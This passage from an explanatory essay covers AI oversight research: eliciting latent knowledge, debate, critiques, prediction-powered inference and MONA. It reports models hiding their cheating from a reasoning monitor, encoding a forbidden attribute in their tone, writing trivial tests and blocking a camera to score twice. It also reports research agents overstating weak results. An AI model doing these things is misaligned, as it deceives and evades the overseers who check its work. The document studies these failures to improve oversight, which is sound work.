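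An experiment published in 2025 by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI supports part of the objection. While they were training a model on programming tasks, it began to write in its reasoning that it planned to cheat. They had a second model monitor the reasoning and penalized the first model when it mentioned cheating. With a strong penalty, the first model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it. The feedback came from an AI monitor instead of a user, and the model was much less far-sighted than the agent Byrnes describes. But the penalty still taught the model to satisfy the monitor, as Byrnes predicts.

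Feedback can still sometimes repair a reward. If a developer notices that a model alters the clock, they can protect the clock so that the next model can't cheat that way. Such repairs depend on somebody noticing the problem, so Byrnes's objection is strongest for problems that users and developers can't see.

### Work that a computer can't check

Much valuable work has no answer key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, web access and $3,000 to spend on using an AI model, and had to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The people who wrote the original papers graded the results.

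The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Both agents began with sensible ideas, much like those of the original researchers. They tested these ideas on small, handpicked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of designing better experiments, and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

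The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with another company's model and software and saw nearly all the same failures. They point out that agents have beaten human experts at several research tasks with a fixed score. One of those tasks was improving the training of a strong model on a weaker model's labels, the problem Burns and colleagues had studied.

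The research group Epoch AI had similar results with its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

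Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Benchmarks rely heavily on questions that a computer can grade, so a company that looked only at the index would have missed the 17-percentage-point difference.

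Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They cite the two rejected papers, which all three helped to study, so this is not separate evidence. The results show a gap, but they don't show that it is growing. In Epoch's tests, the best score rose from 65% to 82% in less than a month. If the two rounds are comparable, the gap may be closing quickly.

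The gap may come from training, since models get far more practice on tasks that a computer can grade, but neither group tested this, and open-ended tasks may simply be harder. Length and messiness alone don't explain the gap. *CRUX*, the project behind the rejected papers, had earlier asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. That job was long and messy, but it had a definite end, which was the app appearing in the store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026).

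The same paper warns app stores to prepare for spam from AI agents. Publication is easy to check, but it doesn't show that anyone wants the app.

A developer could try to turn research into a checkable task by rewarding agents when a conference accepts their papers. But acceptance is another human rating, and a noisy one. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which the conference NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An agent trained on acceptance could also do well by submitting a huge number of mediocre papers.

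### When a result covers the construct

One way to judge a result is to ask whether a person would still accept it after learning how the agent got it. A Go player would accept any win under the rules, however strange the moves. A mathematician would accept that a theorem is true once a checker has verified the proof, provided the formal statement matches the theorem. But a customer would reject a program after learning that it passed the tests by recognizing them, and a patient would not credit a fitness plan for a lower resting heart rate after learning that a new drug had caused it.

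Developers can make a result cover more by writing more tests, keeping some of them hidden, and preventing the agent from changing the scoring software. They can also use a checker only for the part it can settle and ask people about the rest. For the Riemann hypothesis, the proof checker would verify the theorem, and mathematicians would say which version of the proof helps them understand it.

In medicine, the most comprehensive results tend to arrive slowly. AlphaGo Zero had 4.9 million game results in three days, while it takes decades to observe whether a patient has a long, healthy life, and each patient supplies only one such result. A health assistant would have to learn from surrogate measures that change within weeks, such as heart rate and sleep.

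## Supervising models that know more than their raters

When outcomes arrive slowly and no computer can check the work, developers still depend on people's judgments. This gets harder as models improve, because a model can produce a long program or a security plan that raters can't evaluate in the time they have. *Scalable oversight* is the name for methods meant to let people supervise such work. The problem these methods address is worse than raters making mistakes:

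1. A label records what a rater believes.
2. A capable model can learn to predict what raters believe, even when they are wrong.
3. Training rewards the model for matching the label.
4. The model may therefore learn to report what raters would believe instead of what it knows.

In this debate, a model "knows" something if its internal calculations contain the information, whether or not it ever reports it.

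### Two reporters that fit the same labels

The best-known version of the argument is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. The paper describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show after each of many sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief hang a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and steal the real one. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the system has to infer that someone will tamper with the camera, so its network contains the information people need but can't get from the video.

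The developers therefore train a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the network's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to label correctly. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these cases. A *direct translator* puts into words what the network has calculated about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer.

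| What happens | What the rater believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief carries the diamond past the camera | The diamond is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief hides the theft behind a picture | The diamond is there | "Yes" is false, so "No" | "Yes" |

If all the training labels come from cases like the first two rows, developers can't use them to tell which reporter they have. If cases like the last row are included, the wrong reporter fits the labels better. Suppose that 1,000 labeled videos include 20 in which a picture fooled the rater. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches 980. Collecting more labels from the same raters would only push training further toward the simulator.

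The human simulator is a case of label inheritance in which the model gives a wrong answer even though it has the information to give the right one. By contrast, a network that copies a radiologist's grades may never have learned what the grades miss.

### How strong is the argument?

The argument matters only for questions that raters get wrong and that can't be checked another way. When raters are right, a model that predicts their beliefs gives the right answer. When there is another check, such as a proof checker, its result doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

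Models can learn some human errors. Burns and colleagues' student models quickly copied mistakes that followed an easy rule, and the networks trained on knee X-rays predicted radiologists' grades far better than patients' pain. But a model can't predict a rater's random slips, and it may see too few examples of a rare misconception to learn it.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the claim about rewards into two theorems. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the model's beliefs. They assume that an evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess, and they consider models that earn the highest possible expected reward however conditions change.

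- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every such model simulates the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training that judges models only by their behavior can't guarantee an honest one.

One of their examples is a model that labels computer code as correct or faulty. An engineer labels all the training examples correctly, but some later programs contain bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The training examples fit both a model that predicts whether the code works and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict. The two models would give different labels only to the programs with those subtle bugs.

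The theorem about perfect labels shows what may happen, but not how likely it is. It assumes that training doesn't favor any of the models that score best, but real training favors some solutions over others. The direct translator might be easier to learn, since the network already computes where the diamond is, while the simulator also needs a model of human reasoning. But a language model has already learned a good model of human reasoning from human writing. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find.

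The theorem about flawed labels assumes perfect optimization. Real student models are not perfectly optimized, and those trained by Burns and colleagues avoided many of their supervisors' errors. Neither theorem rules out methods that examine the network's internal calculations as well as its answers.

The model also has to know better than its raters. A chatbot may share their misconception, in which case its honest answer would be wrong too. Or it may not have a concept that corresponds to the question. A person thinks of a diamond as being in the room or not, while the model might track what is at every position in space. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes translating between a model's picture of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people and the model describe the world with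 the same variables.

Language models can contain a right answer while giving a wrong one, at least when researchers train them to. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. Simple classifiers that read the models' middle layers could usually recover the correct answer even when the prompt mentioned Bob. On a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful contexts. This result makes the human simulator more plausible, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

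### Helping raters with critiques and debate

One response is to improve the labels. If an AI critic points out the edge of the picture in front of the camera, the rater changes the label to "gone", and training no longer favors the simulator in that case.

In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize computer code. People preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors in AI-written code. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

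In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about long stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote the story, and software checked that the quotations were real.

| Judge | Accuracy without a debate | Accuracy after a debate |
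|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
| A weaker language model | 48% | 76% |

Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Wen and colleagues found that chatbots trained for approval misled their evaluators, but those evaluators heard only one side. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, with people as the debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

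These judges lacked information that a debater could supply with a quotation. A rater facing a very capable model might have all the information and still not understand it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two situations in 2024. Debate helped weak AI judges when only the debaters could see the text. The results were mixed when the judges could see everything, as in mathematics and coding questions, so the evidence for debate is weaker in the situation where people would need it most.

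The size of the gap between overseer and model also matters. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in several games. They rated general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead would normally win ten games out of eleven. They estimated that an overseer 400 points below the model would succeed in 52% of debates but in only 10% of attempts to catch a flaw deliberately hidden in code.

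In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes doubts that AI overseers will help much with future systems that keep learning while they work. Developers would first need an overseer they could trust. To follow what a stronger system is doing, that overseer would then have to learn the same new ideas, and learning them might change its own goals. Spot checks might not save much work either. If an AI has spent six months planning a company, an overseer can't judge one decision without learning most of what led up to it.

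Byrnes offers arguments but no experiments. His point about spot checks seems the most relevant to current systems, because an agent's later steps on a long project already depend on many earlier ones. An overseer might be able to handle this by reading the whole record, but that would be closer to the work of redoing the project than to that of checking a sample.

The argument also applies to better-informed raters. A human simulator could learn to predict what a rater with an AI critic would believe. It would then be wrong in fewer cases, but the remaining ones, where the critic doesn't help, are likely to be the hardest.

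### Training on easy cases and testing on hard ones

Developers can also train a model only on cases that raters can judge and hope it applies what it learned to the harder ones. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues tested this on questions ranging from grade-school science to college-level subjects. Models trained on easy questions usually improved on hard questions 70% to 100% as much as models trained on hard ones did. Labels for hard questions also cost more and contain more errors, so training on easy questions can be the better choice even for a developer who cares only about hard ones.

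These results are encouraging about ability but provide little evidence about honesty. The researchers knew the correct answers to the hard questions, and the easy labels gave no indication that the model's graders would be fooled later. A direct translator and a simulator of a well-informed human would therefore both have done well.

Mallen and colleagues' experiment is a closer test, because Bob's wrong beliefs and the truth lead to different answers. They trained their classifiers on easy questions and tested them on harder ones in the contexts where the model gave Bob's answers. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, compared with 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones. That is a substantial success, although they had built the false beliefs into the model themselves and knew exactly what to look for.

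Another idea uses pairs of situations that look the same on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera. A human simulator must give the same answer to both, because a person would see the same video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. This would penalize a pure simulator. But a reporter could also earn the reward by giving different answers for some irrelevant reason. Nobody could tell whether its answers were correct or swapped without a trusted label for at least one of the two situations.

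### Using what the stronger model already knows

A third approach treats weak labels as a hint about the task and relies on the stronger model for the answers. For example, Burns and colleagues gave their students a confidence reward. It helped the largest students a great deal, but hardly at all when the supervisor's answers were easy to copy. It may therefore do little to prevent a human simulator, which is a student for which human answers were easy to copy.

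In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model without any human labels. Their method searches for a set of answers that don't contradict each other and that let the model predict each answer from the others, then trains the model on those answers. This worked about as well as training on correct labels, both on a benchmark of common misconceptions and on checking solutions to mathematics problems. When guessing an author's gender from a piece of writing, people were right about 60% of the time and the method about 80%.

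The method finds only distinctions that the model already makes. When the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method could not discover it. Consistent answers can also be false. A typical rater's beliefs might be fairly consistent, so consistency alone can't always separate the truth from a widely shared mistake.

The filter built by Uzunoğlu and colleagues also looks inside a network, but it reads the weak supervisor, not the strong student. It still provides a useful comparison between examining a model and asking it. They trained a mid-sized student on a weaker model's solutions to mathematics problems, choosing the solutions in several ways:

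| How they chose the supervisor's solutions | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filter | 19.6% |
| The supervisor's stated confidence | 18.7% |
| The probability the supervisor gave its own answer | 20.7% |
| The supervisor's internal activity | 22.0% |
| Correct labels instead | 22.9% |

Filtering by the supervisor's stated confidence did slightly worse than not filtering. The differences are small, and the supervisor had no incentive to conceal information, but the results suggest that a model's internal activity can carry information about its reliability that its statements don't. To use such a filter on questions no person can answer, developers would have to assume that correct answers involve the same patterns of internal activity as they do on questions people can answer.

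### Getting more from a few trusted labels

A developer who has expert scores for only a few hundred outputs can use them to correct an AI grader's average score over thousands. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for this. Suppose a grader scores 10,000 outputs and averages 0.80. Experts score a random sample of 200 of them, and their average is 0.06 below the grader's average on the same 200. The corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74.

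With f for the grader's score, Y for the experts' score, N for the number of outputs the grader scores and n for the number the experts score, the formula is

corrected average = (average of f over N outputs) − (average of f − Y over n outputs)

and its variance, when the two sets of outputs are separate, is

σ²(f)/N + σ²(f − Y)/n

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in parentheses. In the example, the 200 outputs are among the 10,000, but they are such a small part that the formula is still a very good approximation.

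The first term is small because the grader scores so many outputs. The second depends on how much the gap between the grader's scores and the experts' scores varies from case to case. If the grader scored every output exactly 0.06 too high, this term would be zero, and a few expert scores would be enough.

Suppose each score is a pass (1) or a fail (0), and the grader and the experts disagree on 28 of the 200 outputs. The grader passes 20 that the experts fail and fails 8 that they pass, which gives the average gap of 12/200 = 0.06. For pass/fail scores, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that σ²(f − Y) is the rate of disagreement minus the square of the average gap, here 0.14 − 0.06² = 0.136. The variance of the grader's own scores is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The total variance is 0.16/10,000 + 0.136/200 = 0.0007, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.74 ± 0.052.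 The experts' 200 scores alone would give ± 0.061, so adding the grader narrows the interval as much as about 76 more expert scores would.

Using a poor grader can make the estimate worse than using the experts alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, λ, that sets how much the grader counts. A λ of 0 uses only the experts, and a λ of 1 gives the original formula. The table shows the margin of error in the example for a better and a worse grader, both 0.06 too generous on average.

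| Disagreement with experts | Experts alone | Original formula | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | ± 0.061 | ± 0.052 | ± 0.048 |
| 30% | ± 0.061 | ± 0.076 | ± 0.060 |

The formula also requires the experts' sample to represent the outputs being measured. Suppose experts check a grader on model A's answers and find that it scores them 0.05 too high. The grader then gives A 0.75 and model B 0.83, so subtracting 0.05 from both puts B ahead, 0.78 to 0.70. But if the grader scores B's answers 0.18 too high, B's true score is 0.65 and A is better.

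*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in practice, using a related correction based on how often a grader accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by adding those two rates and subtracting 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect grading scores 1. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Another scored 0.53 on Qwen's answers and 0.18 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' results with the same sample of expert-checked answers led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Experts therefore need to check a sample from each model.

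Training creates the same difficulty, because a model trained to score well with a grader starts producing outputs that the old expert sample did not include. The correction also applies only to the average. It can show that a grader is too generous overall, but not which of the other 9,800 outputs the grader misjudged, so a model trained on the raw scores would still learn those mistakes.

The method also can't correct the experts' errors, because Angelopoulos and colleagues treat expert labels as the gold standard. If a tenth of all outputs pass only because of a flaw that the experts miss too, the true figure is 0.64, but more scores from the same experts would narrow the interval around 0.74. In the vault example, the method would precisely estimate how often experts believe the diamond is safe.

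### Keeping the model within what people can judge

The approaches described so far try to make supervision good enough for a stronger model. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses human judgment to limit what training can teach the model. The name stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it:

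value of an action = reward now + expected later rewards

An agent can therefore learn a first step that looks harmless and pays off later in a way nobody wanted. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

value of an action = reward now + the overseer's approval

The overseer approves an action if it seems likely to be useful later, but doesn't wait to see what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer can see why each step is useful.

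#### Three experiments

The Google DeepMind team first had a language model write ten tests for a programming problem and then write a program to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both get a reward of 0.1 for correctness, and the program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary training, the thorough tests get a total reward of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and the trivial ones get 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Under MONA, writing either set gets 0.1, so training doesn't favor the trivial ones. In the experiment, ordinary training did produce trivial tests. Its measured rewards were higher than MONA's, but its programs did worse on separate high-quality tests.

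In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on them from the rewritten text. The team built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the information in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with more doubt, then used the difference to decide. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model did about as well as it could without that information.

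The last experiment used a simple game in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took exact figures from the team's released data and added small tests in which the overseer was itself a trained model:

| | Ordinary training | MONA with a perfect overseer | MONA with Heath's best learned overseer |
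|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer prevented cheating, but the agent seldom completed the task. Heath trained these agents for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the 11.9% probably reflects too little training. This result doesn't yet show whether a realistic overseer can be both safe and useful.

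All three experiments compare MONA with ordinary training on the same rewards, so the comparison is fair. But the experiments are small, and the team designed each one to allow a particular way of cheating over several steps. The language models had only two steps per task.

#### What MONA gives up

MONA's protection depends on keeping results out of the overseer's approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions a fixed copy of the model then made, the agent again learned to hide nationality. They point out that even a prediction market could cause this problem, because traders might notice the hidden clue and predict a high reward, leading the overseer to approve the rewrite. This restriction is awkward because Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from results.

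The drawback is that an agent won't learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognize. In the earlier example of a game with two styles of play, if the overseer favored the style that looks sound, the agent would win 50% of its games instead of 70%. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol baffled experts at first, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made it difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

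A MONA agent can still do better than one that copies an expert. If the approval accurately measures how well the expert would do after each possible action, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can choose the best action every time.

MONA also does not prevent bad behavior within a single step if the overseer approves it, such as a flattering answer or a program that stores the expected test results. The agent has an incentive to make a step look better than it is, so the two-reporter problem remains within each step. MONA uses the overseer's belief as the reward by design, and is meant to keep each step small enough for that belief to be right.

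Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating people could usually detect and fix. MONA is more appealing when an undetected plan could do more damage. A strange strategy that fails in a game loses only that game, so it would be foolish to give up a 20-point gain in wins. But if an agent manages a power network, the harm from one misunderstood plan might outweigh the benefits of many good ones.

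### What medicine has that AI oversight may lack

Medicine also relies on experts who can all make the same mistake. A panel of pathologists set the standard for AIM-MASH, much as expert raters do for a chatbot. But patients later recover, fall ill or die whatever the panel decided, and those outcomes can eventually show that a standard is bad. For example, survival times showed that pathologists had combined the signs of Hodgkin's disease badly, and patient deaths showed that suppressing extra heartbeats was a poor goal for a drug.

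This correction can be slow. Makena, for example, stayed on the market for 12 years. It also works only when someone records the outcome and compares it with the score. Unlike a tumor examined by a pathologist, a model trained on its raters' approval learns what its raters look for. In the vault, it can also interfere with the camera that is supposed to record the outcome.

An outcome can therefore correct the supervision of an AI system if it arrives before too much harm is done, if someone records it, and if the system can't change the record. AI tasks differ a lot in this respect:

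| Task | Outcome that could expose a bad standard | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting an election or the weather | The event itself | Few, except for distant events |
| Proposing a new drug | Results in patients | Years of waiting and few cases |
| Writing software | Failures in use | A security flaw may stay hidden until someone exploits it |
| Advising on a personal conflict | Whether the relationship recovers | Hardly anyone collects the data |
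| Judging whether a powerful AI system is safe | Whether it causes serious harm | The answer may come too late, or the system may conceal it |

Forecasting resembles medicine at its best, and drug discovery uses the same trials as medicine. Software developers could do more of what clinical researchers do by following AI-written programs for years and checking whether those that reviewers approved failed less often. Researchers could study advice similarly, by asking users months later how things turned out.

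Waiting for the outcome is not an acceptable way to judge whether an AI system is safe. Researchers can instead create cases in which they know the answer and the overseer doesn't, by hiding a flaw in a program or training a model to give false answers, as Mallen and colleagues did. The dental studies of cadavers were similar, but they measured how much real disease the readers missed. Planted flaws test only whether an overseer can catch the kinds of flaw that people thought to plant, and a model that knows more than its raters might find other kinds.
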